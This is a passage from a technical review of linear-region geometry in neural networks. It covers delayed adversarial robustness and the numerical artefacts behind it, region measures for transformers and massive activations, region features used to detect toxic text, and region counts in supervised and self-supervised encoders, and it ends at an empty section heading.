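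One remedy is a larger δ. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the factor can't exceed 10. Another is AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that divides by the square root of the largest v so far, which keeps a long run of tiny gradients from inflating the steps.

The other cause, softmax collapse, affects cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, introduced the term. When the correct class has the highest score, the loss is

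log(1 + Σ e^(−d)),

where the sum covers the other classes and d is the correct class's lead over each of them. Computers usually store such numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. If every lead is 20, each term of the sum is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and adding such terms to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is its derivative with respect to the correct score.

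| Effect | Lead needed, 32-bit | Lead needed, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| The other terms vanish when added to 1 | About 16 | About 36 |
| The other terms are themselves rounded to zero | About 103 | About 744 |

Leads this large are common after very long training. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up all its scores lowers the loss without changing any predicted label. Prieto and colleagues found that weight updates after this point mostly scale the scores in this way.

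Collapse weakens PGD in two ways. If the other terms are nonzero but lost to rounding in the sum, the gradient still pushes the other scores up but no longer pushes the correct one down. If the terms are themselves zero, the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Either way, the network can appear robust even though its decision boundary is as close to the image as before.

The two causes can also act together. During very long training, the loss often spikes suddenly, which researchers call a slingshot. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, eliminated these spikes by using 64-bit precision for only the scores and the loss. In their explanation, collapse removes the gradient for the correct class but not for the others, and this imbalance makes the network's features grow quickly. Eventually some image's lead drops below the threshold, its gradient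 reappears, and Adam takes a very large step. Updates at a spike were typically about 50 times as large as those in the epoch before.

### Removing the side effects

To test these explanations, van den Beemt and colleagues first reproduced delayed robustness. They used the same MNIST setup as Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, a four-layer network of width 200 and 1,000 images. They trained with squared error for 10 million updates and with cross-entropy for 1 million. They also trained a ResNet18 without batch normalisation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 1 million updates. The PGD attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.06.

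They then removed the suspected causes and used stronger attacks. For squared error, they used AutoAttack+, a collection of attacks. For cross-entropy, they used ScaledPGD, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor before computing the loss so that the gradient doesn't collapse.

| Network and loss | Training | Late gain against PGD | Local complexity near training images |
|---|---|---|---|
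| MNIST, squared error | Adam | Yes | Falls late in training |
| MNIST, squared error | AMSGrad | No | Rises, then levels off |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 32-bit | Yes | Drops sharply |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 64-bit | No | Stable |
| ResNet18, squared error | Adam | Small and noisy | Not reported |
| ResNet18, squared error | AMSGrad | Smaller and steadier | Not reported |
| ResNet18, cross-entropy | 32-bit | Large and sudden | Not reported |
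| ResNet18, cross-entropy | 64-bit | Large, but later | Not reported |

On MNIST, changing the optimiser or numerical precision removed both the late fall in local complexity and the gain in robustness. Raising Adam's δ to 10⁻⁴ also prevented the gain. The results held in repeat experiments with other initial weights and other sets of 1,000 images.

Training with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale gradients, separates the two causes. With squared error, training remained stable and accuracy against PGD attacks did not improve in 20 million updates. With cross-entropy, accuracy against PGD attacks rose as softmax collapse increased.

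In the ResNets, 64-bit precision only postponed the effect. Skip connections make the scores of a deep network without normalisation grow quickly, and within a million updates they exceeded the limits of 64-bit arithmetic too. The stronger attacks left almost no robust accuracy in any of the four ResNets. This suggests that batch normalisation also prevents delayed robustness by keeping the values inside the network from growing, so that PGD continues to work.

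The original ResNet result was already surprising. The smallest perturbation in that study was 0.03, almost four times the 2/255 that Croce and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. Even at 2/255, their adversarially trained network misclassified about half of the attacked test images. A ResNet trained without attacked images is therefore unlikely to be almost as accurate under larger attacks as it is without them.

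Van den Beemt and colleagues conclude that delayed robustness is not grokking. The effect of numerical precision supports this, because higher precision helps grokking but prevents delayed robustness on MNIST. On modular addition, Prieto and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit precision.

### The robustness that remains

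On MNIST, networks that had gone through unstable periods kept some robustness even against the stronger attacks, AutoAttack+ and ScaledPGD. These attacks may still have missed some errors, which a verification program could check, or the instability may have made the networks slightly more robust.

Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that dead units, which are off for every training image, could be responsible for this effect. The number of dead units increased in the unstable MNIST networks but stayed level when training used AMSGrad or 64-bit precision. The team conjectures that slingshots kill units and leave an effectively smaller network, which could be more robust, but they did not test this. Liu and colleagues found that in modular division, each spike coincided with a step up in test accuracy, so an unstable period can change more than the numerical quality of the gradient.

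Dead units could also lower local complexity directly, because a unit that stays off throughout a neighbourhood has no boundary there. But dead units can't explain why local complexity began to fall, since the fall started before they accumulated.

Other evidence suggests that some of the late robustness to small perturbations is real. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk reported a late gain against AutoAttack. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) link region migration to a few extremely large values inside the network. They also found late gains against AutoAttack, allowing changes of 0.03 on MNIST and 0.0025 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 change is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, while the 0.06 used in the ResNet experiments is about 15 steps. A network can resist the smaller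 change and fail completely against the larger one, so these results don't contradict the ResNet experiments.

### Whether migration causes robustness

The original argument that region migration causes robustness rested largely on timing, since local complexity fell while robust accuracy rose in many networks. The later experiments show that the same numerical problems can cause both changes. The results with AMSGrad and 64-bit precision don't prove on their own that migration has no effect. If the numerical problems moved the boundaries, and the moved boundaries made the network robust, fixing those problems would also remove the robustness. The stronger attacks are more decisive because they show that most of the apparent robustness was never real, so migration can't have caused it.

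The fall in local complexity is a real geometric change, unlike most of the gain in robustness. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can make PGD fail but doesn't move any region boundary. Large regions around the training images don't guarantee robustness, because the label can change inside a region, as it does for the tent function.

A direct test would move the region boundaries while keeping the optimiser, the precision and the loss calculation the same, and would measure robustness with a verifier. Croce and colleagues' penalty, which enlarges regions, comes closest, but it acts throughout training, so it doesn't reproduce a late migration. For the small perturbations, it would help simply to repeat the training with AMSGrad or 64-bit precision and see whether the gains against AutoAttack disappear. Fahradyan and colleagues used Adam in all their experiments, and van den Beemt and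 colleagues attacked their ResNets only with perturbations of 0.06.

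## Transformers and language models

Fahradyan and colleagues also reported late gains in robustness for transformers. A transformer splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and patches in images, and represents each token by a vector. In each layer, attention first brings in information from other tokens, then an MLP, a small fully connected network, processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the token's existing vector. Most transformers have no linear regions in the strict sense, so any region measure applied to them needs a new definition.

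### Which parts are piecewise affine

Attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to give a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. The output isn't an affine function of the input, because the weights change smoothly with the input and multiply values that also depend on it.

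Most transformers also normalise each vector to a standard length before each step, which isn't an affine operation either, but it can leave the regions unchanged. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, point out that the MLPs in models such as Llama2 have no biases, so a vector and its rescaled version lie in the same region.

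An MLP with ReLU units is piecewise affine, but most language models use smooth units. Swish, for example, computes z/(1 + e^(−z)). ReLU multiplies z by 0 or 1, while Swish multiplies it by a number in between, such as 0.52 at z = 0.1 and 0.99 at z = 5. Balestriero and colleagues treat a Swish unit as a ReLU whose state is uncertain, and use the sign of z to assign an input to a region. Llama's MLP also multiplies each Swish output by a second linear function of the input. The signs of z still divide the input space into regions, but the MLP isn't affine within them. Even if ReLU replaced Swish, it would be quadratic within each region.

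Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, separate out the piecewise-affine part of a transformer. When the text has only one token, that token gets all the attention, so attention reduces to multiplication by fixed matrices. With ReLU units, the whole network is then piecewise affine, although their formula leaves out normalisation. With more tokens, they split the output of attention into this linear part and a displacement caused by the context. The displacement can move the vector into another region, and the vector then continues through the same piecewise-affine network.

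One method for smooth units replaces each activation function with a ReLU network that approximates it. If the outputs of the original network and the resulting network differ by less than ε on every input in a dataset, the linear regions of the resulting network are called the "ε-effective" regions of the original.

The number of effective regions depends on ε. Approximating x² between 0 and 1 with straight pieces of equal width takes 5 pieces for an error of 0.01 and 50 for an error of 0.0001. Comparing the counts of two models would therefore mean little unless both were approximated by the same rule.

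Ma and Wolfinger use the regions to interpret vectors rather than counting the regions. They label each region with the token the model would predict if a vector in it continued without further context. In one test, they gave Phi-2, a small language model, prompts about a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, followed by a question about where the Louvre is. Phi-2 almost never answered correctly, but the label at layer 20 was correct for 56% of the prompts about Paris. The labels help explain what a model computes, but they don't relate its regions to how well it generalises.

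The final layer has an exact geometry. It gives token j the score Wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where h is the last vector, and the highest score wins. This is the same as choosing the token with the smallest value of

‖h − Wⱼ/2‖² − (bⱼ + ‖Wⱼ‖²/4),

because expanding the square gives ‖h‖² minus the score. The formula defines a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, which divides the space into convex cells by distance to a set of centres, with a correction for each centre. Each cell is the decision region of one token. Their number can't exceed the size of the vocabulary, whatever the model has learned, so counting them would say little about generalisation.

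Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, obtain exact regions for attention by dividing the scores by a temperature τ and letting τ shrink to zero. All the weight then goes to the token with the highest score. With the keys fixed, the space of queries splits into convex cells, each containing the queries for which a particular token scores highest. Ordinary softmax gives the largest weight to the same token, and is close to this limit except near the cell boundaries. If two tokens' scores differ by 10τ, the lower-scoring token's weight is about 0.00005.

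For N tokens, H attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), L layers and vectors of dimension d, the maximum number of regions in this limit grows in proportion to

N^(L · min(H, d − 1)).

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) also finds that the number of linear regions a transformer can have grows exponentially with depth. As in the early results for ReLU networks, this number is the maximum over all possible weights, and trained transformers may have far fewer regions.

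### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations qualified on a short text. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2.

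Fahradyan and colleagues propose that such activations cause region migration. The distance from a layer's input x to the boundary of a unit with weights w and bias b is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A unit with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1 has its boundary at a distance of 0.4 from the point x = (1, 1). If the first coordinate of x grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.8. For a unit with w = (0, 1), the distance stays the same because the first coordinate has zero weight.

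Their proof turns this into a condition on the large coordinate, xₖ. Let x₋ₖ and w₋ₖ be the other coordinates of the input and the weights, and suppose that ‖x₋ₖ‖ < η|xₖ| and |wₖ| > η‖w₋ₖ‖ for some η between 0 and 1. The boundary is then farther away than δ whenever

|xₖ| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|wₖ| − η‖w₋ₖ‖).

In the example, with η = 0.1, a first coordinate above 21.2 guarantees a distance of more than 10. Skip connections carry the large coordinate to later layers, where it can have the same effect. In an MLP without skip connections, the large activations faded from layer to layer.

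For a whole layer to have no boundaries nearby, every unit must put enough weight on the large coordinate. With random weights, some of a layer's thousands of units would put almost none on it. The theory also leaves out attention and normalisation, which matters for transformers. If one coordinate dominates a vector of 768 numbers, a common form of normalisation sets that coordinate to about √768, or 28, however large it was before. Further growth then hardly increases the vector's distance from the boundaries, but it shrinks the other coordinates and any small perturbation, unless the layer's learned scaling restores them. Local complexity might therefore fall in a transformer because the neighbourhood shrinks rather than because the vector moves away from the boundaries.

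The large activations may not be the same phenomenon in every network. Sun and colleagues found that the values of these activations hardly depend on the input, so they act like biases. Fahradyan and colleagues track the sum of the three largest activations without a threshold. In their MNIST network, the positions of the large activations depend on the digit, so the activations carry information about the class.

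### Zeroing the largest activations

To test whether the large activations cause region migration, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest ones to zero in three trained transformers: an image classifier (ViT Tiny), a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and the language model Pythia 160M. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random activations. Consistency is the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack.

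| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
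| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Zeroing the largest activations raised local complexity and lowered both accuracy and consistency in all three models, while zeroing random ones made little difference. In an MNIST network with skip connections, zeroing the dominant input to the last layer raised an exact count of the regions on a plane from 3,083 to 4,558.

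This is good evidence that the large activations keep local complexity low in the trained networks, but weaker evidence that they make the networks robust, because zeroing them also damages the models. The later layers were trained with these activations present. Removing a large coordinate xₖ shifts every unit's sum by wₖxₖ, which can put units into states that never occurred in training. The damaged model may also make predictions with less confidence, so that small perturbations change them more easily. The random control doesn't rule this out, because most activations are small and zeroing them barely changes the vector. A fairer control would change the vector by the same distance in another direction.

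Sun and colleagues replaced four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with fixed values. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their usual averages left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the average size of these activations, not on the small variations around it.

Pythia 160M also had very little robustness to begin with, since the attack changed more than 93% of its predictions even when its activations were intact. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 512 predictions. If that was the sample size, zeroing the largest activations reduced the number of unchanged predictions from 34 to 5.

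### Robustness during pretraining

Fahradyan and colleagues also measured Pythia 1.4B at successive points in its pretraining. As its largest activations grew, local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose. Other sizes of Pythia showed the same trend. The changes came earlier in training than in the team's other experiments, and they attribute this to the much larger training set. But many things change together during pretraining. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so some of its rise may reflect the model getting better at predicting text.

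For the language models, the attack changes each number in the token vectors by at most 0.001 in Pythia 160M and 0.01 in the Shakespeare GPT. The changed vector usually doesn't correspond to any other token, so someone who can only type text couldn't produce it. Robustness to this attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness to misspellings or misleading prompts.

The attack was stronger than plain PGD and combined the four parts of AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest successful change, and, for images only, an attack that needs no gradients. The first three ran for 10 steps with five restarts, instead of AutoAttack's usual 100 steps. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant, so very large scores alone shouldn't make it fail.

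Van den Beemt and colleagues found almost no late robustness in ResNets. They too used attacks stronger than plain PGD, but with perturbations 24 times as large as those Fahradyan and colleagues allowed for ResNet18 and the vision transformers. Van den Beemt and colleagues expect that modern architectures with skip connections and normalisation won't show delayed robustness under strong attacks, but they tested no transformers. Fahradyan and colleagues kept layer normalisation in their transformers and still found gains in robustness against their smaller perturbations.

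A better test of whether massive activations cause robustness would be to compare the local complexity and robust accuracy of GPT-2 models with and without them. Sun and colleagues eliminated massive activations in a GPT-2 model by giving it extra learned keys and values that serve as explicit attention biases, and it performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2. Comparing these models would avoid damaging a trained network, but neither team has reported doing so.

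### Region features and toxic text

Balestriero and colleagues used region geometry to detect toxic text. They computed seven statistics for each layer of a language model. Four describe the units' on-off states: the overall average, and the minimum, maximum and standard deviation across tokens. The other three are the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the tokens' distances to the nearest region boundary. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so this gives 224 numbers for each text.

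They trained a linear classifier on these numbers and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 99.2%, compared with 82.1% for the best of six existing toxicity classifiers. A random forest using only the first three layers reached about 95%.

The comparison gives the new features an advantage. The existing classifiers were ready-made models, apparently not retrained on this dataset. Many of the toxic examples were ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at a random position, so a classifier could succeed partly by detecting a sentence that doesn't belong. Inserting harmless sentences into the non-toxic documents would remove this clue.

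The features also did well on the Jigsaw challenge, which uses Wikipedia comments labelled for six kinds of toxicity. Boosted decision trees using the Llama2-7B features reached an average AUC of 99.88% on the official test set, compared with 98.85% for the best competition entry. A linear classifier trained with a tenth of the training labels reached an average AUC of 86.3% on a separate split of the data.

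These results show that a text's position among the regions contains information about the text. A high score reflects one form of representation quality, but it doesn't show that the region statistics are better than the model's ordinary vectors, from which they are computed. The scores also didn't track the model's ability. Llama2-70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama2-7B, but its AUC on Jigsaw was practically the same, at 99.86%. However, both scores were so close to 100% that the test could hardly have revealed a difference.

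### Intrinsic dimension and reasoning

An MLP can use more regions when its inputs vary in more directions. By the hyperplane formula, 50 units cut a line into at most 51 pieces, a plane into 1,276 and a three-dimensional space into 20,876. Attention limits the number of directions because each head's output is a weighted average of the values. Balestriero and colleagues show that the dimension of the combined output is at most the number of non-zero attention weights, summed over the heads.

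Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call a version of this number the intrinsic dimension. They count only the attention weights above a threshold, which they give as 0.1, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Taken literally, this is an odd measure of how widely attention spreads, since if a head attends equally to 20 tokens, every weight is 0.05 and the count is zero. The 2023 work avoids this problem by setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest weight.

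The researchers tested Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on about 300 questions from GSM8K-Zero, a set of word problems that state their own answers and so need no calculation. The model had first answered them all incorrectly. The researchers put one to ten worked examples before each question and measured how much the intrinsic dimension at the last layer changed. Another language model judged the new answers. The larger the increase at the last layer, the more often the answer was correct. An increase at the first layer was not a reliable sign of a correct answer.

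In two control experiments with the smaller model, random tokens or shuffled text replaced the examples. The intrinsic dimension then rose little or fell, yet the model correctly answered about 40% of the questions, all of which it had previously got wrong. Changing the prompt was therefore enough to correct many answers, and only accuracy above that 40% can count as evidence for the measure.

The content of the prompt is a likely confound. Relevant examples can help the model answer and also attract more attention, even if the extra attention doesn't improve the answer. The main analysis also pools prompts with different numbers of examples, and more examples could raise both quantities. Cosentino and Shekkizhar counted regions only in small networks fitted to a sine curve, not in Llama 3, and they describe the connection to generalisation as largely unexplored.

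Later studies use the same term for other quantities, so they don't replicate the result. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use it for the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model reaches a given training accuracy. They trained Gemma-3 4B on solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, written in 14 different styles. Styles that needed fewer parameters tended to give higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Cosentino and Shekkizhar found that higher intrinsic dimension was better, but the two results don't conflict because their measure concerns attention and this one concerns weights.

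*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a third definition, based on the distances between neighbouring vectors inside the model as it works through 50 GSM8K problems. A direct replication of the 2024 experiment would need to keep the attention-based measure and compare prompts with the same number of equally relevant examples.

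## Supervised and self-supervised networks compared

In self-supervised learning, image networks train without labels, using a signal that comes from the images themselves. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared the linear regions of such networks with those of networks trained on labels in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*. They conclude that region measures can be reliable indicators of representation quality.

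### Learning features without labels

Most self-supervised methods for images make two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping, flipping or blurring it. They then train an encoder, the network that turns an image into a vector of features, to give both views similar features. The encoder could do this perfectly by giving every image the same features, but this failure, called representation collapse, would make the features useless.

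Contrastive learning prevents collapse by also pushing the features of different images apart. SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, scales each feature vector to length 1 and minimises

−log [ e^(u·u′/τ) / Σ e^(u·uₖ/τ) ],

where u and u′ come from the two views of one image and the sum covers all the views in the mini-batch except u itself. The constant τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A mini-batch of 256 images has 511 such views. If the encoder collapsed, every view would contribute equally to the sum and the loss would be log 511, or about 6.2, so the encoder has to separate the images to do better. MoCo, another contrastive method, compares each image with a stored queue of features from earlier mini-batches.

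Self-distillation doesn't compare different images. In SimSiam, which Chen and He (2020) introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, a small extra network called the predictor predicts the features of one view of an image from those of another. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted and actual features, and a collapsed encoder can reach its minimum of −1. SimSiam avoids collapse by treating the features to be predicted as constants when it computes the weight updates, which is called stop-gradient. Without stop-gradient, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet photographs fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

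Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%. SimSiam predicts each view from the other and averages the two losses. Without a predictor, one half of the loss pulls the first view's features towards the second's, and the other half does the reverse. The combined gradient then points in the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient, so nothing prevents collapse. BYOL, a related method, uses a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the target features.

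Muthivhi and van Zyl expected these objectives to produce different regions. Making two views similar should encourage the same units to switch on for both, which merges regions, while pushing images apart should split them. They therefore expected contrastive networks to have more regions than self-distilled ones.

### Seven training objectives

They trained encoders on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with seven objectives, for 100 epochs each. Three of the objectives use labels: ordinary classification, triplet loss and SupCon. Triplet loss pulls together the features of two images from the same class and pushes away those of an image from another class. SupCon is a contrastive loss that treats all images of a class as matches. The encoders had about 66,900 parameters for MNIST and 166,000 for Fashion-MNIST. They used SplineCam to extract the linear regions on a plane through three images, one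 each from classes zero, one and two.

| Objective | Type | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Supervised | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | Supervised | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | Supervised | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
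| MoCo | Contrastive | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | Self-distillation | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | Self-distillation | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Most of the self-supervised networks had far fewer regions than the supervised ones. The same was true on Two Moons, where the inputs lie on a plane. Two supervised networks had more than 9,200 regions each on that dataset, while a contrastive one had 4,354 and a self-distilled one had 3,602. The expected difference between contrastive learning and self-distillation did not appear consistently. On Fashion-MNIST, SimCLR had the fewest regions of all seven networks, fewer than half as many as BYOL.

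Muthivhi and van Zyl emphasise that self-supervised networks need fewer regions to reach a similar accuracy. They compare a supervised network, SupCon, which had 7,200 regions at 83.7% accuracy, with a self-supervised one, SimCLR, which had 4,297 at 83.5%. The SupCon figures differ from its final results, so they probably come from earlier in training. Comparing networks at similar accuracy is sensible, and the result suggests that the training objective affects the region count. The count alone does not determine accuracy, since SupCon had two-thirds more regions than SimCLR but almost the same accuracy.

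They call the low counts desirable because, in earlier work, networks with fewer regions were more robust and generalised better. The work they cite is by Croce and colleagues, whose penalty enlarged regions and made robustness easier to prove but usually raised ordinary test error.

### Rank correlations

Muthivhi and van Zyl do not report correlations across the objectives, but their results are enough to calculate them. Spearman's coefficient is

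1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's rank for accuracy and its rank for region count. On MNIST, the classifier, SupCon and BYOL have the same rank for both. Triplet loss and SimCLR differ by one place, SimSiam by two and MoCo by four. The squares add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/336, or 0.61.

| Networks included | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
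|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Supervised only | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Self-supervised only | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| All except MoCo | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Self-supervised except MoCo | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Across all seven objectives, networks with more regions were more accurate. Among the four self-supervised networks, those with more regions tended to be less accurate, but this correlation becomes positive when MoCo is excluded. MoCo had the most regions and the lowest accuracy of the four on both datasets.

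Neither result is strong evidence. If accuracy and region count were unrelated, a set of seven networks would still have a correlation of at least 0.61, positive or negative, about one time in six, and of at least 0.64 about one time in seven. With four networks, three-quarters of the possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, and even a perfect correlation would occur by chance one time in twelve. The second dataset adds less than it seems to, because both sets of results come from the same seven methods with nearly the same settings. Dropping MoCo after seeing its result would not be a fair test either, although it shows how much one network affects the correlation.

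The positive correlation comes largely from the difference between the two groups. All three supervised networks were more accurate than all four self-supervised ones on both datasets, which is unsurprising because the test was to predict labels that only the supervised networks saw in training. The supervised networks also had more regions, except that the triplet loss network had fewer than MoCo on MNIST. Training with labels could therefore explain both the higher accuracy and the larger number of regions.

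Muthivhi and van Zyl also describe an almost linear relationship between region count and accuracy in the self-supervised networks. This relationship is over the course of training, when the counts first fell and then grew while accuracy improved. It does not help predict which of two finished networks has better features. This evidence is too weak to call region measures reliable indicators of representation quality.

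### Other differences between the networks

The networks differed in learning rate, weight decay and batch size as well as in training objective. On MNIST, the learning rate was 0.01 for the classifier, SupCon and SimCLR, 0.02 for triplet loss, 0.04 for SimSiam and BYOL, and 0.008 for MoCo. All except the classifier used a small amount of weight decay. MoCo used mini-batches of 64 images and the rest used 256, so it received about four times as many weight updates in 100 epochs. Li and colleagues found that both learning rate and batch size were related to the number of decision regions, and either could plausibly affect linear regions too.

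MoCo may also have had a larger encoder. Muthivhi and van Zyl describe the encoder as the same for every objective on a dataset, but they list 99,900 parameters for MoCo on MNIST instead of 66,900, and 199,000 on Fashion-MNIST instead of 166,000. A larger encoder would have more regions regardless of what it learned. Among the self-supervised networks, the negative correlation comes from MoCo alone, so encoder size may have contributed to it.

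The choice of plane also limits the comparison. The plane passes through images from three of the ten classes, and its centre, the point equally far from all three images, is an unrealistic blend of them. The networks could rank differently by region density near the other seven classes. The results also give only one value for each network and objective, so they do not show how much the counts vary between random seeds or planes.

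The seven networks' accuracies are surprisingly low. According to *Experimental Investigation of Time Series Classification using a Self-Pulsing Microring Resonator Network* (2025), a linear classifier typically reaches 92.0% on MNIST and 85.2% on Fashion-MNIST. A linear classifier has only one linear region, yet it would beat all seven on both datasets. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), which introduced that dataset, also tested a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which reached about 97% on MNIST and 87% on Fashion-MNIST.

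The image alterations may partly explain why the supervised classifier reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST. Muthivhi and van Zyl used random crops and horizontal flips, which can remove the part of a digit that identifies it or turn it into a shape that never occurs in the test set. Whatever the cause, a classifier with accuracy this low is a poor example of a well-trained supervised network, and its region count may not be typical of one.

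### Training for more regions

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding*, took the opposite view of what makes good features and tried to increase the number of regions. They started from the usual test of an encoder, in which researchers train a linear classifier on its features. Within one linear region the features are Ax + b, so the classifier's score, w·(Ax + b) + c, is also affine in the image x. The classifier can therefore separate images in the same region only with a flat boundary. More regions would let it use more of the encoder's nonlinearity.

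The method records the signs of 128 units in the last layer of a small network on top of the encoder, which gives each image a binary code. It flips each sign at random with probability p and rewards the network when the corrupted code still identifies the image. This pushes the codes of different images apart. If two codes differ in k signs, any path between the two images crosses the boundaries of at least k units.

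On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on the resulting features reached 93.9%, compared with 92.8% for SimCLR. On ImageNet, it reached 65.0%, compared with 66.6% for SimCLR, although Park and colleagues had not searched extensively for good settings there. Linear classification on CIFAR-10 worked best with p = 0.1, while retrieving similar images by their codes worked best with p = 0.4, which requires the codes to be farther apart.

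The small gain on CIFAR-10 can't be credited to additional regions, because Park and colleagues illustrate the increase with a tiny network of two four-unit layers and did not count regions in the large encoders. In ordinary networks, nearly every image may already have its own region, as Sattelberg and colleagues found on MNIST, so the limit that motivates the method may rarely matter. Still, an objective designed to create more regions produced features about as good as SimCLR's, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that fewer regions are better.

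### Elongation and number of sides

Muthivhi and van Zyl also measured the regions' shapes. The average area adds little, because on a fixed plane it follows from the count.

For elongation, they draw a box around each region with its sides parallel to the axes of the plane. If s is the length of the box's shorter side and l that of its longer side, the eccentricity is

√(1 − (s/l)²).

This differs from the eccentricity of Humayun and colleagues, which compares distances between corners. It is 0 for a square box and approaches 1 for a very long one.

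This measure of eccentricity depends on a region's orientation, since the box does not turn with the region. A rectangle ten times as long as it is wide has an eccentricity of 0.995 when it is parallel to an axis, but 0 when it is turned by 45 degrees, as its box is then square. The axes are also arbitrary, because one of them points from the centre of the plane towards whichever image came second in the calculation.

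Averaging over regions that point in all directions removes some of this arbitrariness, but it gives very different shapes similar averages. Randomly turned rectangles would average about 0.69 if their length were three times their width, about 0.79 if it were ten times their width, and only 0.83 if they were infinitely thin. The networks' averages lie between 0.73 and 0.80, so large differences in elongation could produce small differences in the results. Fitting the narrowest possible box at any angle would measure elongation better.

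The results are also inconsistent across datasets. Muthivhi and van Zyl report that self-distillation produces more elongated regions than contrastive learning. This holds for their averages on MNIST. But on Fashion-MNIST, BYOL had the lowest eccentricity of all seven networks, and on Two Moons, the self-distilled network had the lowest of the four tested.

The number of sides differs even less, averaging between 3.52 and 3.57 per region for every objective on both datasets. A simple counting argument explains why such averages hardly vary, and Fan and colleagues use it to prove that the average is at most four for a network with two inputs.

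A four-sided window starts as one region, and the units' boundaries can be added one piece at a time, with each piece cutting straight across one region. Each cut splits a region in two and becomes a side of both new regions, which adds two sides to the total. The ends of the cut usually land partway along two existing sides and split them, which adds two more. For example, cutting a triangle across two of its sides produces a smaller triangle and a quadrilateral, so three sides become seven. After k cuts, there are k + 1 regions with at most 4 + 4k sides in total, an average of at most four per region.

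This argument also works for deep networks, because a bent boundary is still straight within each region it crosses. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* shows more generally that the average number of neighbours per region is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. On a plane, this again gives four.

The average number of sides is exactly four unless some cuts pass through existing corners, where they add fewer sides. The observed average of 3.5 is therefore slightly puzzling. Rounding may have removed very short sides, turning some quadrilaterals into triangles.

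### Region counts as a warning of collapse

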